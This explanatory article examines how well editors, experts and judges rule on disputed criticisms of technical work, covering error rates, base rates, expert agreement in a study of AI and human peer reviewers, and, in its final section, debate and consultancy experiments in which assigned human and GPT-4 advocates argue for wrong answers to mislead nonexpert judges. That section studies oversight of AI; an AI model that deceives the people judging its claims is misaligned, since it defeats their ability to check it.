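# How accurately people judge disputed criticisms of technical work

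## What it means to judge an objection correctly

A referee may claim that a proof has a gap, or a reader may claim that a program computes the wrong quantity. If the author disagrees, a journal editor, a conference committee or a court may have to decide who is right. Researchers have studied such decisions in peer review, law and laboratory experiments, but they have not always measured the same thing.

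Suppose a paper on deaths during heatwaves compares the pandemic years with earlier years using a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. A reviewer objects that the test assumes independent observations, but the authors included several regions for each heatwave, and neighbouring regions have the same weather. The authors reply that the test does not assume independence, because textbooks describe it as "distribution-free". The editor, who may not be a statistician, must decide whether the objection is correct.

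The reply is invented, but the objection comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist raised the independence problem while rating an AI reviewer's milder complaint about small samples. The objection is valid. "Distribution-free" means that the data may follow a curve of any shape, but the test's p-values still depend on independence. With 12 heatwaves before the pandemic and 10 during it, the gap must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. Entering each heatwave as nine regional figures lowers that threshold to about 0.19 under the usual large-sample formula, although the extra rows add little new information.

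An objection here means a specific claim that a piece of technical work contains an error or defect. The adjudicator is the person or body that decides whether a disputed objection is valid, in this case the editor. Upholding an objection means ruling that it is valid.

### Four tasks that look alike

Finding errors is a separate skill from judging objections, and much of the recent work on automated review measures only the first. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. These figures don't measure how well any of the systems would judge an objection that somebody else had raised.

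Ruling can be much easier than finding. In one of the papers that Kim and colleagues studied, the authors described a wireless sensor patch that took 800 readings a second. An AI reviewer opened the submitted code and found a pause of half a second in the main loop, which limits the device to about two. The expert who rated this criticism remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. Once someone has pointed to the line, though, checking it takes a minute. (What follows from it takes longer: the expert still wrote "if this code is correct".)

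The difficulty of judging an objection depends on what evidence would settle it. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) sorts real conflicts between reviewers and authors by cause: the reviewer misunderstood the paper, overlooked a detail in it, or started from a false belief about the field. A careful reader can often resolve the first two kinds from the manuscript alone. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) turns checking the manuscript into a procedure for complaints that something is missing. An automated checker may declare the complaint refuted only if it quotes at least eight consecutive words of the paper as evidence, and valid only if it lists at least three terms it searched for. It may also answer that the paper has part of what the reviewer wanted, or that the text cannot settle the matter. The last verdict fits the heatwave dispute, because no sentence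 in the manuscript determines what the test assumes.

The same checker has instructions to ignore whether a criticism is important, which is a separate question from whether it is valid. Kim and colleagues first asked whether the main point of a criticism was correct and clearly stated. Only if it was did they ask how significant it was, and then whether the evidence for it sufficed. One AI reviewer complained that a particle physics paper did not document its fitting choices well enough for outsiders to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the complaint irrelevant, since the collaboration keeps such material internally and nobody expects the paper to include it. Likewise, rerunning the heatwave test on one figure per heatwave might lead to the same conclusion. The objection would then matter less but still be valid, and an editor who dismissed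 it as harmless would be judging its importance when the dispute was about its validity.

Finally, an editor can adopt someone else's judgment of an objection. *Hands-Off or Hands-On* (2026) reports interviews with area chairs, the people who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers at a conference. When reviewers disagreed, five area chairs relied on the reviewers whose expertise was closest to the paper, and five worried about whether they should overrule reviewers at all. Deferring to the best-qualified reviewer may be sensible, but the ruling is then only as good as that reviewer's judgment. The Rebuttal Bench in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) explicitly guards against such deference. The solver must decide whether an author's reply resolves each of a reviewer's concerns, and it may not treat the reviewer's statement that they are satisfied as proof. Some replies are fluent but substitute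 a weaker experiment for the one the reviewer requested.

### Two rates instead of one score

An objection is valid or invalid, and the adjudicator upholds it or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Two rates describe them. The valid-upheld rate, s, is the share of valid objections that the adjudicator upholds. The invalid-upheld rate, f, is the share of invalid objections that the adjudicator upholds. A perfect adjudicator has s = 1 and f = 0.

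Both rates are necessary because a single accuracy figure mixes them. Imagine two editors who each rule on the same 100 objections, of which 50 are valid:

| | Lenient editor | Strict editor |
|---|---|---|
| Valid objections upheld | 45 | 25 |
| Valid objections rejected | 5 | 25 |
| Invalid objections upheld | 25 | 5 |
| Invalid objections rejected | 25 | 45 |
| Correct rulings | 70 | 70 |
| s | 0.9 | 0.5 |
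| f | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| s − f | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Two editors can each judge 70 of 100 objections correctly but make different mistakes. One often upholds invalid objections, so authors have to repair work that was sound. The other rejects half of the valid objections.

The last row measures discrimination, or how well an adjudicator separates valid from invalid objections. It is zero for anyone who rules by tossing a coin, and also for anyone who upholds everything, since s and f are then both 1. The two editors discriminate equally well by this measure but differ in leniency, which is how readily they uphold objections, valid or not. Greater leniency raises both s and f. The measure separates discrimination from leniency well enough for comparing studies, but not perfectly. An editor who upholds almost nothing will have s and f near zero, and therefore a difference near zero.

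Accuracy also depends on the share of objections that are valid. If only 10 of the 100 are valid and both editors keep their rates, the lenient editor is right 54 times and the strict one 86 times. If 90 are valid, the lenient editor is right 86 times and the strict one 54 times.

Real collections of criticisms can be more lopsided than that. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two experts independently rated 908 criticisms. They agreed that 743 were correct and 36 were incorrect. Someone who upheld all 779 of these without reading them would be right 95% of the time but have a discrimination of zero. Having only 36 incorrect criticisms also makes the estimate of f imprecise, since each one moves it by almost three percentage points.

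### How many upheld objections are valid

Someone who acts on a ruling, for instance by retracting a paper, needs to know how likely it is that an upheld objection is valid. That depends on s and f and also on the base rate, π, the share of all submitted objections that are valid. Out of N objections, πN are valid and the adjudicator upholds a fraction s of them; (1 − π)N are invalid and the adjudicator upholds a fraction f of those. The share of upheld objections that are valid is therefore

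πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a fairly accurate adjudicator upholds 90% of valid objections (s = 0.9) and 20% of invalid ones (f = 0.2). At a base rate of 0.5, 500 of every 1,000 objections are valid. The adjudicator upholds 450 of those and 100 of the 500 invalid ones, so about 82% of the upheld objections are valid. At a base rate of 0.05, the same adjudicator upholds 45 of 50 valid objections and 190 of 950 invalid ones, so only about 19% of the upheld objections are valid.

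Better detection of valid objections would hardly help in the second case, since even s = 1 raises the share only to about 21%. Bringing the share back to 82% would require lowering f from 0.2 to about 0.01. An adjudicator who looks trustworthy on an even mix of good and bad objections can therefore be nearly useless as a filter when most objections are bad.

When nearly all objections are valid, the rejections become unreliable instead. At a base rate of 0.95, 950 of every 1,000 objections are valid and 50 are invalid. This adjudicator rejects 95 of the valid objections and 40 of the invalid ones, so about 70% of the rejections are mistakes.

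Ordinary peer review is probably nearer to this end. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) found factual errors about the paper in 4.8% of review comments in natural language processing and 2.5% in the natural sciences. These figures are not the base rate, because a comment without such errors can still be a bad objection. Authors also concede many valid comments, which presumably leaves a worse mix for the adjudicator. The base rate may be quite different for machine-written objections produced in bulk. One configuration in Litvak's test produced 704 comments on ten papers and caught 66 of the planted errors, but nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct. The base rate also depends on what critics stand to gain by objecting.

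### How a study can know who was right

Calculating s and f requires knowing which objections were valid. A study's reference standard, a term from research on medical tests, is whatever it uses as the true answer when scoring adjudicators.

One way to know which objections are valid is to damage a paper and record the damage. Litvak's first set of planted errors was too easy for the models, so he also removed text, in one case the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. In *FLAWS* (2025), a language model picks a claim in a paper and plants an error meant to invalidate it. An objection that identifies the damage is almost certain to be valid, which makes s easy to estimate. Estimating f also requires objections to sound work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore includes an untouched copy of each paper beside three damaged copies with up to four errors each. But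 published papers have their own faults, as Litvak notes about his ten, so an objection to an untouched passage may be valid.

A planted error is also not always a real error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 40 of its planted errors, in which 33 were judged to be genuine, 2 to be no errors at all and 5 to be ambiguous. It is unknown how closely planted errors resemble the ones that scientists make. Planted errors have a further limitation for studying disputes, because they have no author who believes in them and will defend them.

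Experimenters can supply the missing defender by using questions with known answers. They take, say, a physics problem with a checked solution, assign one advocate to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and count how often a judge chooses correctly. Most experiments on debate work roughly like this. Experimenters can use many judges, set the base rate and compare procedures cleanly. But the questions must already be settled, unlike those facing an editor at the edge of a field. The judge also knows that one of the two answers is right, whereas an objection to a paper may be half right.

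Some real disputes are settled by later events, such as an author withdrawing a proof or a replication failing. Medical researchers also check early judgments against later evidence. *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, a study of patients with chest pain, treated the diagnosis that stood after a year of follow-up as correct, and the physicians who confirmed it did not know the first guess. The researchers considered this standard imperfect but the best available to them. This method can mislead when some cases are never followed up. *Symptom checkers*, a survey of research on self-diagnosis software, found no study that had investigated even a random sample of the patients the software had sent away as low priority. Similarly, if nobody returns to rejected objections, the valid ones among them never count against the adjudicator, and s looks better than it is.

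Judging with hindsight can also be unfair. Kim and colleagues quote an expert who found an AI reviewer's criticism "actually fine" but marked it incorrect because the supporting study appeared two years after the paper under review. Later resolution of a dispute can show that an objection was valid without showing that the person judging it could have known that at the time.

Where none of this is possible, studies rely on agreement among experts. Medical researchers do this routinely because most conditions have no single error-free test, as *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) explains. The great advantage of this approach is that it works on real objections to real papers. Its weaknesses, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, include strong personalities who dominate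 consensus meetings, poor agreement between members, and experts who already know the result of the test they are helping to evaluate.

Expert labels may also reflect something other than validity. Kim and colleagues told their experts to mark a criticism "Not Correct" if they had even slight doubt about it, including doubt about whether the reviewer had stated the point clearly, so a valid but unclear objection could be marked incorrect. Song and colleagues, who reused these ratings, found that many of the criticisms marked incorrect contained errors of judgment but no factual errors. Conversely, one expert accepted several criticisms as reasonable while noting a lack of expertise in the analysis concerned. Even high agreement would not guarantee correct labels, since experts who share a mistaken belief will agree on the wrong answer.

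Mistakes in the labels distort the measured rates because an imperfect standard can count a correct judgment as an error, as *Addressing the need for economic modelling* notes for medical tests. The distortion can be large when few objections are invalid. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 objections are valid, and that the experts mislabel 5% of the valid objections and 5% of the invalid ones. They will label 140 objections invalid, of which 45 are valid. An adjudicator who never makes a mistake will uphold those 45, and the study will report an f of 32%.

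## How far experts agree on which criticisms are valid

When nobody knows whether a criticism is valid, researchers can ask a second expert. Kim and colleagues did this for 908 of their 2,960 criticisms. The two experts agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but they agreed much less often on which criticisms were wrong.

### How the experts rated the criticisms

Of the 82 papers in the study, 73 came from *Nature Communications*. Thirty-eight were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. For each paper, the researchers collected the first-round reports of up to three human reviewers and split them into individual criticisms, mostly following the reviewers' bullet points and numbering. They also had three AI systems (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) review the same early version of the manuscript. The AI reviewers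 could open supplementary files, run code and search the web, but could raise at most five criticisms per paper.

The 45 scientists who rated the criticisms included 23 faculty members and 9 doctoral students. The researchers recruited them by email and let them choose papers they felt qualified to judge. Nobody trained them or gave them practice cases. They spent 469 hours on the task, or about seven minutes per rating. The rating sheets labeled the AI reviewers as AI, so the scientists knew which criticisms came from machines.

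The three steps of the rating were correctness, significance (on a three-level scale) and sufficiency of evidence. The table shows the average share of each reviewer's criticisms that the scientists marked correct, and the share they gave the best mark at all three steps.

| Reviewer | Correct | Best mark at all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
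| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. GPT-5.2 still scored higher than that human on the combined measure, and the other two scored about the same, mainly because the scientists found more of the AI reviewers' correct criticisms significant.

The human rows may be skewed because each scientist named a paper's best and worst human reviewers after rating all the criticisms, so the best reviewer's criticisms were likely to have scored well. The criticisms that two experts rated avoid this problem because they also include those from middling reviewers. In that set, about 90% of the marks for human criticisms and 86% of those for AI criticisms were "correct".

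The choice of papers may partly explain why these shares are high. *Nature* and its sister journals had published all 82, so the collection contains no criticisms of papers that failed review. The scientists also judged the criticisms without seeing the authors' replies, which the researchers had removed from the review files. A reply can show that a criticism is wrong. One criticism, written by Claude Opus 4.5, was that a paper on air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The expert found that the paper corrected for this bias in lines 489 to 496. An expert who missed those lines might have accepted the criticism, but in a real dispute the author would have pointed to them. A reply can also mislead, as the one about "distribution-free" tests in the heatwave example would. The study therefore measures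 how experts judge criticisms without replies, which may be easier or harder than deciding a dispute.

### Why one agreement rate gives two very different scores

Kim and colleagues report agreement between experts separately for human and AI criticisms. The counts below follow from their figures, and the last row is calculated from the counts.

| | Human criticisms | AI criticisms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
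| Both experts said "correct" | 470 | 273 | 743 |
| Experts split | 87 | 42 | 129 |
| Both experts said "not correct" | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| Total | 568 | 340 | 908 |
| Agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| If one expert said "not correct", chance that the other did too | 20% | 54% | 36% |

Both experts marked about 82% of the criticisms correct, they split on 14%, and both marked 4% incorrect. Kappa and AC1 both adjust the agreement rate for agreement that might have come about by chance. They have the same form,

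(p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two statistics differ only in how they calculate c.

For Cohen's kappa, c is the agreement that would result if the experts kept their overall frequencies of "correct" and "not correct" but handed out the marks at random. Across both experts, 88.9% of the marks were "correct". Two people marking at random with that frequency would both say "correct" for 0.889² = 79.1% of criticisms and both say "not correct" for 0.111² = 1.2%. They would agree 80.3% of the time without reading anything. Kappa is therefore (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28. (Strictly, the calculation uses each expert's own frequency, but the average gives the same result to two decimals.)

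Gwet's AC1 models chance agreement differently. It assumes that experts know the answer for some criticisms and guess the rest with 50/50 odds. It estimates how often they guess from how evenly the marks are divided, since frequent guessing would produce a fairly even split. If m is the share of marks that are "correct", chance agreement is c = 2m(1 − m) = 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197. AC1 is therefore (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82.

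A large majority of "correct" marks lowers kappa and raises AC1. Kappa assumes that such a majority would produce a lot of agreement by chance, while AC1 assumes that it means the experts rarely had to guess. The marks alone cannot show which assumption is right. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox.

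That is a reasonable choice if the question is whether a second expert would give the same mark. But in a dispute someone has to pick out the invalid objections, and high overall agreement is weak evidence that experts can do this. The last row of the table is more useful here. Both experts rejected 36 criticisms, which gives 72 "not correct" marks that the other expert confirmed. The experts split on another 129, which gives 129 "not correct" marks that the other expert contradicted. The other expert therefore confirmed 72 of 201 "not correct" marks, or about 36%. Random marking would give 11%, so the experts did much better than chance. Still, if an editor dismissed a criticism on one expert's word, a second expert would usually disagree.

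When one expert rejected a human criticism, the other agreed only 20% of the time. Both experts rejected just 11 human criticisms, so a few different marks would have changed this figure considerably. When one expert marked a criticism of any kind correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, although random marking would have given 89%.

The choice of statistic can even reverse a comparison. Both experts considered 743 criticisms correct, but they gave the same mark for significance to only 60% of them. Compared with correctness, significance has a slightly higher kappa (0.31) but a far lower AC1 (0.44). Kim and colleagues conclude that significance is the most subjective of their three judgments. Raw agreement and AC1 seem to support that conclusion, but kappa does not.

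A smaller study also found weak agreement on validity. In a pilot for *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), the project's own researchers judged weaknesses that reviewers had identified in papers. Their agreement on whether a weakness was valid had an alpha of about 0.18 (alpha corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed better on what a weakness was about, with an alpha of 0.78 on whether it concerned novelty and 0.45 on whether it concerned insufficient evidence. Raters can evidently understand a complaint in the same way and still disagree about whether it is right.

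### Why experts split

Kim and colleagues report how often experts agreed but not why they disagreed, though the experts' comments and the criticisms themselves suggest several reasons. Some criticisms can hardly be called correct or incorrect. One human reviewer of a quantum chemistry paper asked whether the authors would advise combining their method with a more elaborate one, and remarked that this could be an important application. An expert who likes the idea may mark the criticism correct, while another who finds it irrelevant may not. An expert wrote of a different criticism, raised by GPT-5.2, "it is worth discussing it, I wouldn't say it is correct or incorrect", but the form did not offer that option.

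Other criticisms combine several claims. *ReviewScore* (2025), a project on detecting misinformed review comments, found that its annotators' ratings diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises or relied on an unstated false one. The annotators were implicitly weighing the premises against one another. In the heatwave dispute, for example, a reviewer might write that the test assumes independence, that neighbouring regions are not independent, and that the reported difference is therefore an artefact. The first two claims are true, but the third does not follow, because the difference might remain under a proper test. Experts could reasonably disagree about this objection, with one upholding it for its main point and another rejecting it for its conclusion.

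Kim and colleagues' rule was that the slightest doubt made a criticism "not correct", which favours rejection here. But the experts still had to decide what belonged to the main point, which AI criticisms stated under a separate heading and human ones, written as ordinary paragraphs, did not. This may be one reason experts agreed more often about which AI criticisms were wrong than about which human ones were. *ReviewScore* instead breaks a criticism into its premises and has annotators rate each one. This shows where annotators disagree, but a mistake about a single premise can reverse the verdict on the whole argument.

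AI reviewers also made a type of mistake that is easy to verify. In 37 comments, experts complained that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper, as with the air pollution correction. Two experts who look at the right page will agree about that. Experts have more trouble agreeing about conventions. They complained in 54 comments that an AI reviewer had ignored a field's norms, and in 46 that its demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Whether such a demand is wrong, or merely unimportant, depends on what a specialist considers normal practice, and specialists in neighbouring subfields may have learned different practices.

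Finally, an expert in a paper's subject is not always an expert in every method it uses. The scientist who accepted several criticisms admitted to lacking expertise in the analysis, but others may have given criticisms the benefit of the doubt without saying so.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

If every criticism is either valid or invalid, exactly one expert was wrong about each of the 129 criticisms on which the two experts disagreed. At least 129 of the 1,816 marks, or about 7%, were therefore wrong. Without further assumptions, the marks don't show how many more were wrong, because both experts might be wrong about any number of the criticisms on which they agreed.

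Suppose, then, that the two experts are equally good, with the same s and the same f, where marking a criticism correct counts as upholding it. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one expert's mistake about a criticism does not make the other's more likely. (This requires, among other things, that all valid criticisms are equally hard to judge, and all invalid ones as well.) With π as the base rate, the share of marks that say "correct" is

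m = πs + (1 − π)f,

and the share of criticisms that both experts mark correct is

b = πs² + (1 − π)f².

The study gives m = 0.889 and b = 0.818. These are two equations with three unknowns, so they cannot determine s, f and π. Subtracting m² from b and rearranging gives the condition that s and f must satisfy:

(s − m)(m − f) = b − m² ≈ 0.0274.

If the experts never reject a valid criticism, then s = 1 and s − m is 0.111. Then m − f is 0.0274/0.111, or about 0.25, so f is about 0.64. The table compares this solution with two others. All three assume that the experts do better than chance, and all three reproduce the observed counts of 743, 129 and 36.

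| | s = 1 | s = 0.95 | s = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0 |
| s − f | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Valid criticisms among the 908 | 627 | 800 | 878 |
| Invalid criticisms among the 908 | 281 | 108 | 30 |
| Invalid criticisms that both experts marked correct | 116 | 21 | 0 |
| Share of marks that were right | 80% | 90% | 92% |

In the left column, the experts recognise every valid criticism but also uphold nearly two thirds of the invalid ones, so all 129 splits concern invalid criticisms that one expert failed to reject. In the right column, the experts never uphold an invalid criticism, and all 129 splits concern valid criticisms that one expert wrongly rejected. On the commonly used scale of Landis and Koch (1977), an AC1 of 0.82 counts as "almost perfect" agreement, yet experts could reach it whether they are excellent or rather bad at spotting invalid criticisms.

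Neither extreme is very plausible. The experts were told to reject when in doubt, so they presumably rejected some valid criticisms, which would rule out s = 1. An f of zero would mean that they caught every invalid criticism while spending about seven minutes on each rating, sometimes outside their own specialty. The truth probably lies between these extremes, but the range is wide. At s = 0.95, an expert would still uphold 44% of invalid criticisms.

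The right-hand solution also explains how kappa could be so much lower for human criticisms than for AI ones even if experts judged both equally well. Experts with an s of about 0.92 and an f of 0 would produce both sets of marks if about 1% of the human criticisms and 7% of the AI criticisms were invalid. When almost nothing is invalid, most "not correct" marks are mistakes, and a second expert will seldom repeat them. The agreement figures also fit experts who never reject valid criticisms, but f would then have to be about 0.80 for human criticisms and 0.46 for AI ones, which would mean that experts are much worse at recognising an invalid criticism when it comes from a human.

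These possibilities would be easier to tell apart if half of the criticisms were invalid. The experts in the right column would then reach a kappa of about 0.85, and those in the left column only about 0.22. Researchers could get this mix by adding criticisms they know are wrong, though that would make the material less natural. A third independent expert would also help, because the share of criticisms that all three mark correct provides the missing equation.

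All of this assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which is the most doubtful of the assumptions. Some criticisms are harder than others, and two experts may share a mistaken belief. Shared errors increase the experts' agreement without making them more accurate, so the true f for any given s would then be higher than in the table.

Using language models as additional raters does not solve this problem. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same 908 criticisms. The models agreed with individual experts on correctness about 82% to 88% of the time, close to the 86% agreement among the experts. However, marking every criticism correct would match the average expert 89% of the time. The models agreed with each other more often, 89% to 92% of the time, and the gap was much larger for significance. The models seem to share a standard that differs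 somewhat from the experts'. Kim and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence on whether that standard is closer to the truth.

The models were also poor at predicting where the experts would disagree. The researchers sorted the possible pairs of ratings into ten classes, such as "both correct but different marks for significance", and asked each model to name the class for every criticism. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 44% of the time, GPT-5.4 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29%. Always naming the most common class would have been right 33% of the time.

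### Errors that evaluators share

The strongest evidence that experts' errors are not independent comes from an experiment on whole reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, to rate the quality of reviews from 1 to 7. 7,740 authors, reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of several papers) produced 24,638 evaluations. Good and bad reviews can both contain valid and invalid objections, so these ratings measure something broader than validity, but they show what can influence people who judge criticism.

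For the experiment, the researchers picked ten reviews of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and put phrases like "the first weakness of the paper concerns the fact that" before existing points. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. The researchers randomly assigned 458 evaluators, none of whom had seen the original reviews, to rate either a short or a long version.

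The long versions scored 4.29 on average and the short ones 3.73. If one evaluator of each version is picked at random, the long version has a 64% chance of receiving the higher score, counting ties as half. The difference was smaller among meta-reviewers (0.39 points) than among ordinary reviewers (0.58), but there were only 124 meta-reviewers and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so it is unclear whether experience reduces the effect of length.

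Evaluators also rated four specific qualities on a five-point scale. Padding had the largest effect on coverage, at 0.83 points. The effect on substantiation was smaller, at 0.31 points, but it matters more for disputes because evaluators were told to judge whether a review's objective arguments were grounded in the paper and correct. The padding had not changed those arguments. The study used only ten reviews, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others, and nobody has shown that padding makes experts uphold an invalid objection. But the results do show that many evaluators can make the same mistake for the same irrelevant reason.

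Goldberg and colleagues counted how often two evaluators who had rated the same two reviews ranked them in opposite order. Leaving out ties, which made up 29% of the comparisons for overall quality, the evaluators disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, depending on what they were rating. Random scores would give 50%. Reviewers of papers at the same conference in 2016 had disagreed at a similar rate.

If each evaluator independently ranks a pair of reviews correctly with probability a, two evaluators disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). A disagreement rate of 30% then implies that a is about 0.82. But if both evaluators prefer one review because it is padded, they will agree, and their shared error will raise the estimate of their accuracy.

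The same difficulty affects the statistical model the researchers fitted to the scores. It divides each score into the quality of the review, the general leniency of the evaluator, and a remainder specific to that evaluation. For evaluators who had not handled the paper at the conference, quality accounts for an estimated 34% of the variation in scores, leniency for 15% and the remainder for 50%. The model counts whatever evaluators agree on as quality, which includes any shared preference for longer reviews. The effect of padding was about three quarters of the model's standard deviation for quality.

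Better evidence on accuracy requires papers whose flaws are already known. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers invented a manuscript with deliberate errors, had it reviewed, and asked editors to rate the reviews. The editors' ratings correlated somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewers found. So editors can recognise useful criticism to some extent, but the correlation does not show how they would have ruled on any single objection.

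Authors have another reason to misjudge criticism of their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated both a review recommending acceptance of their paper and one recommending rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length, and other people's average ratings of them were within one point of each other. The authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average, and even on substantiation the difference was 1.28 points on the five-point scale. The ratings affected neither the reviewers nor the papers, so the authors had nothing to gain by favouring positive reviews.

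The gap probably arises partly from resentment or self-deception and partly from authors' knowledge of their own papers. They know those papers better than anyone else and may notice real errors in negative reviews that outsiders miss, a possibility the matching cannot exclude. Still, the gap is so large that authors' ratings are a poor reference standard for whether criticism is valid.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which each of 22,977 papers received one AI review, labelled as such, in addition to its human reviews. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones, on a five-point scale, for accurately identifying technical errors. They also considered AI reviews somewhat more likely to make technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points,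 and more likely to overemphasise minor issues.

Authors saw larger differences between AI and human reviews than committee members did. One possible reason is that the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so authors never read in one that their paper should be rejected. This cannot be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough. The length of the AI reviews may also have contributed, though some respondents complained that they were too long. Biswas and colleagues did not vary either factor experimentally, and they collected opinions about technical errors without checking whether the errors were real.

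## Nonexperts judging between better-informed advocates

The editor in the heatwave dispute knows less about statistics than the critic and less about the paper than its authors. Researchers have put judges in this position in experiments where better-informed advocates argue over questions with known answers. Most of this work comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that people will have to assess claims by AI systems that know more than they do. The judges in the main experiments were people, as were most of the advocates in one of them.

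### How debate and consultancy work

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems to tell the truth. Exposing the other side's false claims helps a debater win. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, since otherwise debate would reward skilled lying.

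Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people in both roles. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge received a question about a short story and two possible answers, one of them correct. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge could not.
2. The judge wrote down how likely each answer seemed at the start, which was nearly always close to 50%.
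3. Each debater wrote an opening statement for the answer they had to defend, without seeing the other's statement. A statement could contain 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew that these were genuine.
4. The judge commented or asked questions, gave new probabilities, and either stopped or asked for another round.
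5. In later rounds the debaters took turns, but the judge saw neither speech until both were finished. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and the delay could have given them away.

In consultancy, a single consultant replaces the two advocates and argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time. The judge must decide whether to believe it. The consultant had twice as much space per round as each of the two advocates, so that judges could read the same amount of argument under both procedures.

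Michael and colleagues scored judges by the formula

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who stops immediately with 50% on each answer scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25, but one who ends with 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.4. The formula therefore rewards judges for reporting their real degree of confidence and for stopping once another round would teach them little. Debaters had a simpler aim, since their score depended only on the probability that the judge gave to their own answer.

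A consultancy resembles an objection that the author never answers. If believing the consultant counts as upholding the objection, s is the share of correct consultants whom judges believe and f is the share of wrong ones whom they believe. Half of the consultants are wrong, so the judge's accuracy is

A = (s + 1 − f) / 2,

and discrimination is s − f = 2A − 1. The same formula holds for a debate if one of the two debaters, picked at random, counts as the critic. An accuracy of 50% then means a discrimination of zero, and 75% means 0.5.

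### Judges who cannot read the text

The earliest results with people were discouraging. In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues found that neither single-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading comprehension questions.

Michael and colleagues used longer debates and chose hard questions, which most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle. The stories were science fiction, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. The 19 debaters and judges included 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

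Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies, in which they heard only one side. Discrimination was therefore 0.68 in debates and 0.48 in consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, as the design intended, judges must have rejected about 12% of the honest ones, so most of their mistakes in consultancies came from believing dishonest consultants.

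Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Judges scored −0.89 on average in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The consultancy score is worse than the −1 they could have got by stopping immediately at 50%. The charge for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of this. Judges in consultancies were right more often than chance, but they were so confident when wrong that they lost all the points they had gained.

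The difference in accuracy between the two procedures is less certain than it appears. Michael and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04, but their test treats every session as independent, even though several questions could concern the same story and the same judges appear many times. This is the heatwave objection again, and the researchers raise it themselves and report additional checks. They had also been collecting debates for about four months before they developed the consultancy procedure, and the participants changed over time.

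When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. The AI advocates quoted less than half as much new text as the human ones, often repeated quotations, and seldom responded to their opponents' arguments. They also lied badly, which helped judges reach the correct answer 87% of the time when the AI consultant was dishonest. Judges were right only 74% of the time when it was honest, because it could not fully remove their suspicion that it was lying.

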